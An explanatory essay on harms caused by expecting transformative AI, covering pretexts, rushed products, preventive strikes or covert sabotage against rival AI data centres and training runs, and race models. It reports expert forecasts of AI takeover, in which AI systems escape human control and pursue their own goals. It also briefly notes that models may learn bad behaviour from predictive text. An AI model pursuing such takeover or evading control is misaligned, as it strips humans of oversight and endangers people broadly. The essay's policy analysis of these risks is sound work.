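# Harms Caused by Expecting Transformative AI, Whether or Not It Arrives

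## How expecting transformative AI can do harm before it exists

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Researchers disagree about when it will come, and some doubt that it will come at all. Governments, companies and individuals still act on the expectation by funding laboratories, writing export rules, borrowing for data centres and rethinking careers. Much of this is ordinary prudence, but some of it does harm, and part of that harm would occur even if the technology never appeared.

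"Transformative" describes AI's effect on the world, while two related terms describe what a system can do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. An AGI would not be transformative if nobody used it, and a collection of narrower systems might be transformative even if none of them were AGI. People use all these terms loosely. Fisher and Severini (2025) use the term AGI in *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of how people argue about AI's future, but admit that they have no very precise definition in mind. So two officials who both "expect AGI by 2028" may be expecting quite different things.

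An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the dates at which a stated level of AI might arrive. If $T$ is the arrival date, a timeline gives $P(T \le t)$ for every date $t$. The blog Cold Takes, in an older series about AI that could automate scientific research, put the probability of such AI at more than 10% within about 15 years and thought it more likely than not within the century. In conversation, people usually reduce this distribution to a single year, often the median. But someone whose median is 2028 gives a 50% chance that the AI will arrive later or never, which is also the chance, by their own estimate, that treating 2028 as a deadline is premature.

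### Belief-caused harm

Belief-caused harm is harm that follows from someone's expectation about future AI and would occur even if that AI never came. The test is whether the harm would still happen if AI progress stopped tomorrow. Suppose a country bombs a rival's data centre to keep the rival from building superintelligence, and people die. Those deaths are belief-caused harm because they would remain even if all progress stopped the next morning. But if engineers in 2030 build a system that escapes their control and shuts down a power grid, the harm comes from AI itself, because nobody would build that system if progress stopped tomorrow.

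The definition also requires that the harm result from an expectation, because the counterfactual alone would include too much. Criminals who clone voices with software already on sale would also carry on if progress stopped, but their crimes don't depend on anyone's expectations about the future.

If AI progress stopped and everyone knew it, investors who had lent money against future AI profits would lose it because of the halt. Those losses still count, since the investors lent the money on an expectation. A harm can also pass the test even if the belief behind it was reasonable. A mayor who evacuates a hospital before a hurricane with a 40% chance of landfall may be acting well, and frail patients may die on the road whether or not the storm arrives.

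### Three routes from belief to harm

People can do harm by acting on their own belief about what AI will soon do. For example, the director of a regional health service might close the training course for interpreters because she expects AI to interpret between doctors and patients who don't share a language in every clinic within three years. Her current interpreters could then see no future in the job and leave within months. Without interpreters, patients would start consenting to operations they don't understand.

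**A firm may act on what it thinks a rival believes.** For example, the board of a medical software firm might expect no breakthrough but think that a competitor does and will rush its product out to capture the market first. The board halves its own testing so as not to be late, and the product recommends wrong doses. This can happen even if neither firm expects a breakthrough, because each may be hurrying in the mistaken belief that the other does.

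Fisher and Severini trace the idea that competition would drive AI development to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction author. Vinge argued in 1993 that people had so much to gain from superintelligent machines that they would do anything to build them first. Fisher and Severini add that belief in a coming transformation itself creates pressure to seek a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain that goes to whoever reaches a technology first.

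**Citing a belief as a pretext.** An interior minister has wanted for years to read private messages without a warrant. He tells parliament, without believing it, that superintelligence is two years away and that the police cannot wait for the courts.

Here parliament's belief is the one that matters. If members vote for the power because they expect superintelligence, that expectation has caused the harm, even though the minister never shared it. If they would have passed the law anyway, the harm isn't belief-caused. Accusations of pretext are common in real debates about AI and hard to prove. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who in 2023 divided people who warn about AI into naive ideologues and "self-interested opportunists", meaning chief executives who would profit if regulation kept out new competitors. Such executives plausibly would profit, but that doesn't show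 they are insincere, because people can sincerely believe claims that benefit them.

### When the AI arrives and when it does not

Whether the AI arrives and whether people act on the expectation are separate matters, which gives four cases.

| | The AI arrives in the expected period | The AI does not arrive in the expected period |
|---|---|---|
| **People act on the expectation** | Preparation may pay off. Belief-caused harm is still possible. | False alarm: people bear the cost of acting and the event does not come. Belief-caused harm is possible. |
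| **People do not act** | Complacency: the event finds them unprepared. | No preparation, and no need for it yet. |

Belief-caused harm doesn't all belong in the false-alarm cell, because it can occur even if the AI later arrives. Suppose the software meant to replace the interpreters arrives in year three, exactly when the director said it would, and works beautifully. The patients of years one and two still had no one to explain their operations. The director was right about the date but wrong about what to do in the meantime. A later arrival also wouldn't undo the harm to people who took a wrong dose from hurried software, or whose messages the police read. Under the definition, the harm must be one that *would* occur without the AI, but the AI may still arrive.

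The table simplifies in two ways. "Act" covers everything from buying a textbook to starting a war, and many actions in the top row harm nobody. The rows can also affect the columns, since people who invest heavily in AI because they expect it to be transformative may bring transformative AI sooner. The table also can't show whether a false alarm is worse than complacency, because that depends on how likely each is and how much harm it would do.

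### Why the belief is widespread, and partly well founded

Talking people out of expecting transformative AI is not an available remedy for the harms this expectation causes, because the expectation is not plainly silly. As of late 2026, AI is advancing very quickly, and some of the evidence suggests that it is speeding up.

One of the most detailed pieces of evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic is the company that makes the Claude models. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewing roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models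 on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year.

The factor of two is uncertain. Lorica notes that it falls to 1.4 when one includes models from other laboratories, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. That range runs from almost no acceleration to a near tripling of the speed of progress. Readers also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of this evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations".

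However, Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI). A result that contradicts the researchers' own forecast deserves somewhat more trust than one that confirms it. Mowshowitz also writes that the assessment moved many people towards shorter timelines, so it is now a cause of the belief as well as evidence for it. Two weeks later, another METR team, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), looked at public models and added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. Everyone should therefore consider a wider range of timelines, both shorter and longer.

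Some experts go much further than METR did. Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI and headed the US government's AI Safety Institute, opened a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) transcribes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge on Earth as humans are now, and one person could no more stop them than stop the US military.

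In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, Christiano estimated about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down, and a takeover risk over that year closer to 10% than to 1%. These are one expert's judgements. Headlines tend to leave out such probabilities; Field (2026), in *‘Sock puppets’*, covered the lectures under a headline about "a three-year alarm bell". By Christiano's estimate, somebody who acts as though superintelligence were certain within a year has about a two-in-three chance of being wrong, but ignoring the possibility is also a mistake, and quite possibly a worse one, because the event would be so large.

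The main contrary view in late 2026 is that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the speed of social change, even if AI is powerful. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, where they call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, and somebody has to reform the trials before patients benefit. An earlier essay by two of them, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, uses "normal" to include major technologies such as electricity and the internet.

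Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended tasks. This affects how to interpret METR's estimate, which mostly concerns the first kind. If Kapoor and colleagues are right about institutions, well-informed people can raise a false alarm by correctly predicting when a capability will exist, then assuming that hospitals, courts and employers will have changed by the same date.

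### What the public expects

Polls show that most Americans are now concerned about AI. Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reports an October AP-NORC poll in which 64% of adults said so. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys to see how much wording affects such results, and found that it matters a good deal. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, 37% chose it, leaving 52% more concerned than excited and 9% more excited than concerned. But negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

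*미국인 10명 중 9명 "AI, 기대보다 우려"* (김, 2026), an article on a South Korean news site, reports on an autumn CNN poll of 1,206 adults. The poll found 88% worried and 12% hopeful about the possibility that AI will someday surpass human intelligence. Roser's point about middle answers applies here, because the two shares add up to 100% and leave no room for anyone in between.

Worry is a poor measure of expectation. A person can be very worried about a 2% chance of catastrophe, or certain that superintelligence is coming and delighted by it. None of these figures gives the date by which people expect anything. The CNN poll came closer to measuring expectation when it asked about respondents' own finances, which 48% thought AI would affect for the worse and 18% for the better. Public opinion also mixes hope with concern. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising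 quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not to stop it. So a politician or an employer who invokes coming AI will find an audience ready to take the claim seriously, which is enough for it to serve as a pretext.

### Separating progress, belief and business

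Sociologists of technology have long treated expectations as causes in their own right. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, builds on work by van Lente and Beckert to argue that a shared picture of a future technology attracts money and suggests that the opportunity will soon pass, so people commit before there is anything to inspect. Vague promises outlast narrow ones because their backers can reinterpret them after a disappointment. The paper's term "deep hype" refers to promises set so far ahead that nobody can check them now. Christiano's forecast fits that description badly, since the year he spoke of will soon be over. More importantly, the mechanism works just as well for true expectations as for false ones. Investors had to believe in the first railways to finance them, for example. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, regards the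 field's name as a marketing term from the start, when John McCarthy coined it in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project. That may be right, but we can't judge what engineers built under that name seventy years later by its origin in a funding pitch.

Harm caused by beliefs about future AI progress is hard to study because those beliefs tend to occur together with real progress and ordinary business motives. All three were present at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just urged the whole industry to slow down, and that it was preparing what might be the largest stock market flotation ever.

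The redactions in METR's assessment are a small example from that period of a decision whose motive outsiders cannot determine. Anthropic said that they were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A company that sincerely feared a race to superintelligence would withhold such information and give that reason, but so would a company that only wanted to keep its methods from competitors. Outsiders also err towards cynicism. Fisher and Severini quote Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who told the US Congress that policy conversations often treat talk of AGI as a pipe dream or "a marketing ploy", while the scientists and engineers at large technology companies pursue it as "an entirely serious goal".

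Some evidence helps show whether expecting transformative AI caused a decision. If a plan existed before anyone in the organisation mentioned AI, the expectation probably didn't cause it. People who give up money or power for a stated belief probably hold it. Internal forecasts and minutes would resolve more cases, but they seldom become public. Even with those records, the expectation may turn out to be only a partial cause. When a firm with falling sales dismisses staff and cites AI, for example, the expectation may have made the cuts deeper or earlier without being the reason for them. In that case, it caused only the extra harm from cutting more jobs or cutting them sooner.

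## Fear of a rival's AI as a motive for attack

Starting a war is the most destructive thing a government could do because of an expectation about AI. No country has yet attacked another to stop it from building AGI, but policy analysts now discuss the option in public. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, recommends that US officials rehearse a crisis in which China is close to AGI, to work out when and how Washington might intervene. Jacob Stokes, the former White House official who wrote the report, includes military strikes on Chinese data centres among the measures to consider, possibly before China has AGI. The title of OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, slightly overstates the recommendation, since Stokes asked officials only to study strikes.

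Such a strike would be a preventive attack, made now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A state makes a *preemptive* attack when it thinks its rival is about to strike. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND notes that preemptive war may be legal, but merely preventive war usually isn't. The possible targets he lists include laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power stations, AI models, and the people who build or finance them. The methods include missiles, cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination. States have used or considered nearly all of these methods against other countries' nuclear programmes.

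### Preventive war as a commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that agreed on who would win could both do better by dividing the stakes without fighting. In his 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War", the political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why they may fail to do this. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both to superintelligence. The first is that each government has private information about its own strength, which it has reason to hide or exaggerate. Satellites can photograph a data centre but not the algorithms running inside it. The second is a commitment problem, in which a state that is about to become much stronger can't credibly promise not to use that strength. Robert Powell's 2006 article "War as a Commitment Problem" showed that large, rapid shifts in power can produce this problem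 even if both governments know everything about each other.

A simple version of the model has two states dividing a prize worth 1 in every period. The prize could be territory, trade or influence. If they fight, the winner keeps the whole prize from then on. The state deciding whether to attack has a chance $p_1$ of winning now and $p_2$ of winning later, after its rival has built better AI. War reduces its payoff by $c$ per period. The discount factor $d$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the state values the next period relative to this one.

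Averaged over time, attacking now is worth $p_1 - c$. If the state waits, the most that its rival can offer this period is the whole prize, worth 1, and this period has weight $1-d$. From then on the rival is stronger, and has no reason to offer more than the state could get by fighting at that point, which is $p_2 - c$. If that number is negative, the state would sooner lose the prize than fight for it, so the value of the later war can't go below zero. The future has weight $d$. So the state attacks if

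$$p_1 - c > (1-d) + d\,\max(0,\; p_2 - c).$$

With $p_1 = 0.6$ and $d = 0.9$, three cases come out as follows.

| Believed $p_2$ | Cost of war $c$ | Value of attacking | Best value of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Attack |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.505 | Peace |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | Peace |

In the case that ends in war, both sides could have done better. If the rival also loses 0.1 by fighting, it expects $0.4 - 0.1 = 0.3$ from war, so any permanent division that gave the worried state between 0.5 and 0.7 would be better for both. The rival would sign such an agreement, but the worried state can foresee that the rival could break it once it had its AI.

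Only the *believed* $p_2$ enters the comparison. If leaders believe their chance will fall to 0.1, they attack, even if the true figure is 0.55 and waiting would have been slightly better. Their belief causes the same deaths even if the rival's AI is years away or never arrives.

Attacking can be the better choice even if leaders aren't sure that their chance of winning will fall. Suppose they think it will fall to 0.1 with probability $q$ and otherwise stay at 0.6. If war costs 0.1, waiting is worth $0.1 + 0.45(1-q)$, and attacking becomes the better choice once $q$ exceeds about 11%. If war costs 0.4, $q$ has to exceed 44%. CNAS can therefore consistently say that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance" and recommend studying an intervention, because even a modest chance of dominance can make attacking the better choice for a government that expects the costs of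 war to be low.

The last case in the table is a crude picture of nuclear deterrence. Fighting costs 0.6, so attacking is worth 0, while waiting is worth at least 0.1 however bad the later prospects are. With these numbers, any cost of 0.5 or more rules out an attack. But this result assumes that the later value can't fall below zero, so the worst possible future is losing the whole prize. Leaders who expect a superintelligent rival to destroy their country may think that far worse than losing a prize. If they value it at −0.2 per period, waiting is worth $0.1 - 0.18 = -0.08$, and attacking a nuclear power looks like the better option.

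### How likely such an attack is

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND have applied this kind of reasoning to AGI in detail. In the newsletter *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) quotes their four variables: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well different preventive strategies would work, the costs of those strategies, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. The model above includes the first three, and the fourth affects how bad leaders expect the future to be if they wait. Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect the change to be fast and the first-mover advantage to last.

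If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, as the "normal technology" view predicts, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to risk an attack.

In a 2025 working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash analyse three scenarios in which preventive pressure might lead to war and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. A retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings but states the second in terms of preventive attacks, which include much more than wars. These findings are judgements drawn from scenarios, and there is no record of past AGI races from which to calculate how often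 they lead to attack.

Their variables suggest why the holder of a monopoly might be the more tempted of the two. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has to attack a rival that is already ahead, before anyone has seen what AGI can do. Say it gives itself a 0.4 chance of winning and expects war to cost 0.35. Attacking is then worth 0.05, less than the 0.1 it can get by waiting even if it expects to have nothing afterwards. A state that already has AGI may expect the technology to make its attack both more effective and cheaper. With a 0.9 chance of winning now, a 0.5 chance once its rival catches up, and a cost of 0.1, it compares 0.8 with 0.46. (These numbers are only illustrative, but it takes quite different ones to reverse the result.)

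If Burdette and Demelash are right about this, a war over AGI that nobody ever builds would have to be of the less likely kind, because the more likely kind is fought to defend an AGI monopoly that a state already has. The harm from a war to defend a monopoly could still be belief-caused, since the attacker would be acting on a forecast of what its rival's AI would do.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation game with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers, in which both teams believed that reaching AGI first would bring them enormous power. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The game is weak evidence about how often real governments would take such risks, because players know that nobody will die and the moderator's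 own view of the world determined how dangerous the export ban was.

Most accounts suggest that Beijing does not currently see itself as close to a decisive defeat. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writes that Chinese experts view the competition as gradual and care about applying AI as much as about having the best model. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that scaling up language models will lead to superintelligence. Mueller adds that China might be content to let the United States get there first and then copy the results, and an attack would destroy what it hoped to copy.

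These beliefs could change quickly. Within weeks, METR's assessment of Anthropic led many people in the field to expect transformative AI sooner, and intelligence services presumably read such documents too.

### Whether AGI would undo nuclear deterrence

The motive for attack depends largely on what a rival's AGI could do to a country with nuclear weapons. Fearon argues that it could not do very much. To escape the threat of nuclear retaliation, a state with AGI would need either to destroy all its enemy's weapons in one strike or to build a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at almost the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would all have to succeed, and nobody could rehearse the operation. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the odds of success.

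The defender has many simple countermeasures. It can disconnect its command systems from outside networks, build decoys, and choose between plans by tossing a coin in a private room. Even a highly intelligent AI couldn't predict the toss, because it would lack the necessary information. If the rival had a perfect missile shield, the defender could smuggle warheads in by other routes. Fearon admits that all these measures would fail against an AI capable of effective mind control, but he considers such an AI fanciful.

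He uses North Korea to show how little a rival's wealth matters against nuclear weapons. Its economy is tiny beside those of South Korea, China or the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. So even if AGI made one country enormously richer, that country still couldn't conquer a nuclear rival. In the model, $p_2$ falls much less than people fear and $c$ remains high.

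Delaney puts the chance that a country which alone built superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage at more than 50%. A reader who had also spent time on the question commented on the essay that the chance was below 10%, mainly because it is so hard to overcome an enemy's ability to retaliate. The attack threshold in the example where war does little damage was 11%, which falls between the two estimates.

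Mueller argues that the rate of progress towards AGI, and even the consequences of reaching it, matter less for stability than what decision-makers believe about them. A government that wrongly believes its rival will soon be able to launch a disarming first strike has the same motive to attack as one that believes it correctly. So even if Fearon is entirely right about the technology, his argument can calm only leaders who hear it and accept it. Fearon acknowledges that short timelines could be more destabilising because they leave more room for panic. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike.

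Mueller does not predict war either. For AI to cause one, leaders would need a new motive to fight and deterrence would have to fail, and he points out that deterrence has mostly worked for the past 80 years even though governments have had plenty of reasons to hate each other. Deterrence is weakest against small attacks. A large missile strike on American data centres would be impossible to hide and might bring nuclear retaliation, but a corrupted training run or a fire at a substation might look like an accident. Leaders who expect to stay anonymous also expect to lose little by attacking. In the model, this is a low $c$, and it can justify an attack even if leaders believe the rival's AI would reduce their power only slightly. But if investigators trace the sabotage, the victim may retaliate and a larger war could follow.

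### Whether faster progress would be safer

Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in the long, unclear period before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell how far their rivals have come or what they intend, and so assume the worst. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress would shorten the unclear period if it were open enough for governments to follow. AGI might then help by forecasting how each side would react in a crisis.

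Kreps's case depends on her assumption that governments and competing firms can see test results, the scale of training and other signs of capability. The redacted evidence in METR's assessment suggests that this openness may be hard to arrange even within one country. Kreps also expected full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, which is hard to reconcile with the pace of progress in 2026. By her own argument, though, a shorter wait could be good. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed itself is dangerous, partly because competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety.

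In the model, speed is dangerous for a different reason, which is that a sudden loss of power can make bargaining impossible. With $p_1 = 0.6$ and war costing 0.1, the state attacks if it expects its chance of winning to fall below about 0.544 in the next period. The rival can compensate for a fall of 0.05 with a generous offer. If the chance falls from 0.6 to 0.1 in ten such steps, the two sides can strike a new bargain at each step, and neither has reason to fight. If the same fall comes all at once, no offer can compensate for it, and the state attacks.

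Kreps mostly discusses Fearon's first cause of war, private information, while this result concerns Fearon's second, commitment problems. A fast, fully visible race would reduce the first problem but worsen the second, because everyone could see exactly how quickly the balance of power was about to change. Nobody has good evidence on which effect is larger. Mazarr doesn't expect the question to arise, because he thinks superintelligence will come in many small steps, at different times in different fields. He may be right, but even he concedes that leaders who believed in a sudden leap might act on that belief.

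### Mutually assured AI malfunction and its alternatives

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of attack to create stability. They called the idea mutually assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutually assured destruction of the Cold War. They argued that a state seeking superintelligence endangers every other state if it loses control of the system, and has the others at its mercy if it keeps control. Its rivals will therefore sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly degrading its training runs or, in the extreme, by bombing its data centres. Since every government knows this, none dares to try for a monopoly. The three men combined MAIM with controls on the spread of AI chips and with continued competition, and thought that MAIM already described the position of the leading powers.

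A strength of MAIM is that it accounts for the commitment problem. A state's promise not to misuse superintelligence gives its rivals little assurance, so MAIM relies on threatening to stop that state from building it. But this only works if governments can carry out the threat and know when to do so.

RAND researchers objected within days, first in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). As Mazarr later restated their case, neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to strike. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival acted could also block the attack, which gives states a reason to hurry.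 Worst of all, the result would be what the RAND team called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government watches the other with near paranoia and stands ready to start a war over ambiguous signs.

The first objection is much stronger against bombing than against covert sabotage, which might need only one well-placed intruder. But covert sabotage can fail as a deterrent, because a state that doesn't know who ruined its training run, or that blames a bug, won't learn what will happen if it tries again.

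The comparison with the Cold War is also misleading. Mutually assured destruction kept the peace because each side could retaliate after a first strike, so neither could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, both sides would have to stay ready to strike first. The belief that a rival was close to superintelligence would then start an attack, even if it were false.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the Cold War idea of being able to survive a first strike. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to cripple and to develop defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as these change. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the AI race or slow it down.

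Rideout affects two values in the model. If data centres are dispersed and duplicated, a rival's attack on them achieves less, so the rival's $p_1$ is lower. If the United States expects that it could defend itself even after losing the race, it might believe $p_2$ is 0.55 instead of 0.1, and it then has no reason to attack. This does not require anyone to settle when AGI will arrive, but leaders have to trust the defences, which must exist before the crisis. Mueller had already noted in his 2025 essay that such protection is mostly paid for in advance and that private companies may resist the loss of efficiency.

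Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", adds formal pledges by Washington and Beijing not to attack each other's AI programmes. He admits that the two governments trust each other too little for pledges alone to achieve much, which is the commitment problem again. According to CNAS, the American and Chinese leaders talked about AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, where the two sides could discuss such pledges.

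### Iraq in 2003

The invasion of Iraq is the best-known modern case of a preventive war over weapons that did not exist. In October 2002 US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. Congress authorised the use of force that month, and the invasion began in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country, found no stockpiles and concluded that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. The war killed more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians and about 4,500 American troops.

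The case fits the model closely. American leaders were confident of winning, expected a cheap war and thought that a nuclear Iraq would be much harder to deal with. Private information made things worse, because Saddam had a reason to leave some doubt: he wanted Iran to suspect that he still had the weapons. Better evidence became available before the invasion but didn't stop it. UN inspectors had been back in Iraq since November, and two weeks before the invasion the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme.

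It is harder to say how far the belief caused the war. Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy defence secretary, said in 2003 that officials had chosen the weapons as their main argument for bureaucratic reasons, because everyone could agree on it. Some of them plainly wanted to remove Saddam anyway, and for them the weapons may have been partly a pretext. But many members of Congress and much of the public seem to have supported the war because they believed in the threat.

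A possible war over AGI differs from the Iraq war in three important ways. Iraq could not retaliate against American cities, but China can, so the expected harm from war is far greater. The weapons Iraq was suspected of having were also of a familiar kind that inspectors could look for, whereas they cannot inspect the military effects of an AI system that no one has built yet. Finally, the belief about Iraq's weapons was false when people acted on it, while rapid AI progress is real and the expectation of AGI may be correct. It would therefore be a mistake for a government to cite Iraq as proof that warnings about AGI are exaggerated.

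A false alarm over AGI would be harder to recognise than the one over Iraq. The world learned that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction because the invaders occupied the country and searched it for more than a year. A missile strike on a Chinese data centre would leave nothing comparable to search. The attackers could claim that China had been months from AGI, and nobody could show that they were wrong.

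### What to tell leaders

In his discussion of the RAND research, Clark describes a problem for people who brief governments about powerful AI. Leaders need to know about AGI to prepare for it, but if they come to believe that it will suddenly and permanently transform the balance of power, they might attack to stop a rival from getting it. Clark expects most people to immediately answer that keeping leaders uninformed is crazy, but he doesn't think this settles the matter.

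Mueller advises whoever is leading the race not to oversell the military potential of AGI if its rival is already nervous. That is sensible, but honest briefings can be dangerous too. An adviser who sincerely puts the chance of a decisive Chinese lead at 15% has to say so, and in the model 15% is enough to make a leader attack if they expect to lose little in a war. The same briefing should also cover what the attacker would lose, how long an attack would delay the rival, and Fearon's reasons for doubting that AGI could overcome nuclear deterrence. Otherwise, leaders who hear only when AGI might arrive may assume the worst about the rest.

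Mueller notes that the US government has a small voice in this debate compared with companies and individuals who have strong incentives to talk up AGI to attract investment. If US officials avoided the subject, rival leaders would still hear about it, mostly from those companies and individuals.

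## Predictions that help to bring about what they predict

Americans who say that China is racing to build AGI may persuade China to start. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton called this kind of claim a self-fulfilling prophecy, a false description of a situation that leads people to make it true. His example was a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear that it is failing and all withdraw their money, which makes the rumour look like a good forecast.

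AI companies and AI models, like governments, might fulfil a prediction about AI in this way. People who fear AI have founded companies to build it before somebody worse does, and AI models may learn bad behaviour from text that predicts it.

### A race that neither country wants

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models the race as a game between two countries. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that takes resources away from reducing risks. The country that builds AGI first receives $A$, and the other receives a smaller amount $B$ from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to $x$. If either accelerates, both lose $c$,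 which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

Suppose the rival stays at the baseline. Accelerating then raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to $1-x$, which is worth $(0.5-x)(A-B)$, but it also brings the cost $c$. If the rival accelerates, both countries pay $c$ anyway, and accelerating raises the chance from $x$ back to 0.5, which is worth the same amount. So accelerating is each side's best choice, whatever the other does, if

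$$(0.5-x)(A-B) > c.$$

Abraham and colleagues give no numbers, so take $A=10$, $B=2$ and $x=0.25$. The left-hand side is then 2.

| Choices | Payoffs if $c=1$ | Payoffs if $c=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at the baseline | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |
| One accelerates, the other doesn't | 7 and 3 | 5 and 1 |
| Both accelerate | 5 and 5 | 3 and 3 |

If $c=1$, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries accelerate and get 5, although both would have got 6 by going slowly.

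If $c=3$, each country does best by copying the other, so its choice depends on what it predicts the rival will do. With these numbers, a government should accelerate once it thinks the probability $q$ that the rival will accelerate exceeds one third. An intelligence report that raises its estimate from 20% to 40% is enough to start a race, even if the rival intended to go slowly. Once the rival notices, it accelerates too, and the report comes true. Each side ends up with 3 instead of 6.

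Nobody has built AGI, so governments can only guess at $A$, $B$, $x$ and $c$, and $q$ is a guess about another government. Exaggerating the first-mover advantage can also do damage. If leaders believe that $A$ is 16 instead of 10, the left-hand side rises to 3.5, and accelerating becomes the best choice even at $c=3$.

The probability that AGI will arrive at all has no effect on this condition, because the prize and the cost both come only with AGI. Timelines do matter in a second version of the game, in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn ordinary returns from AI until it does. Let $p$ be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. Let $C$ be what each country earns per round if both go slowly, and $F$ what a country earns by accelerating alone. If each country sticks to one pace until AGI arrives, both can stay at the baseline as long as

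$$\frac{1-p}{p}\,\big[(0.5-x)(A-B)-c\big] < C-F.$$

With $c=1$ and $C-F=0.5$, this holds only while the chance of AGI in each round is below one third, so a forecast of earlier arrival can start a race without changing anyone's opinion of the rival. With $c=3$, such a forecast has the opposite effect, because hurried AGI is then worse than the risk of losing, and a nearer danger is a stronger reason for caution.

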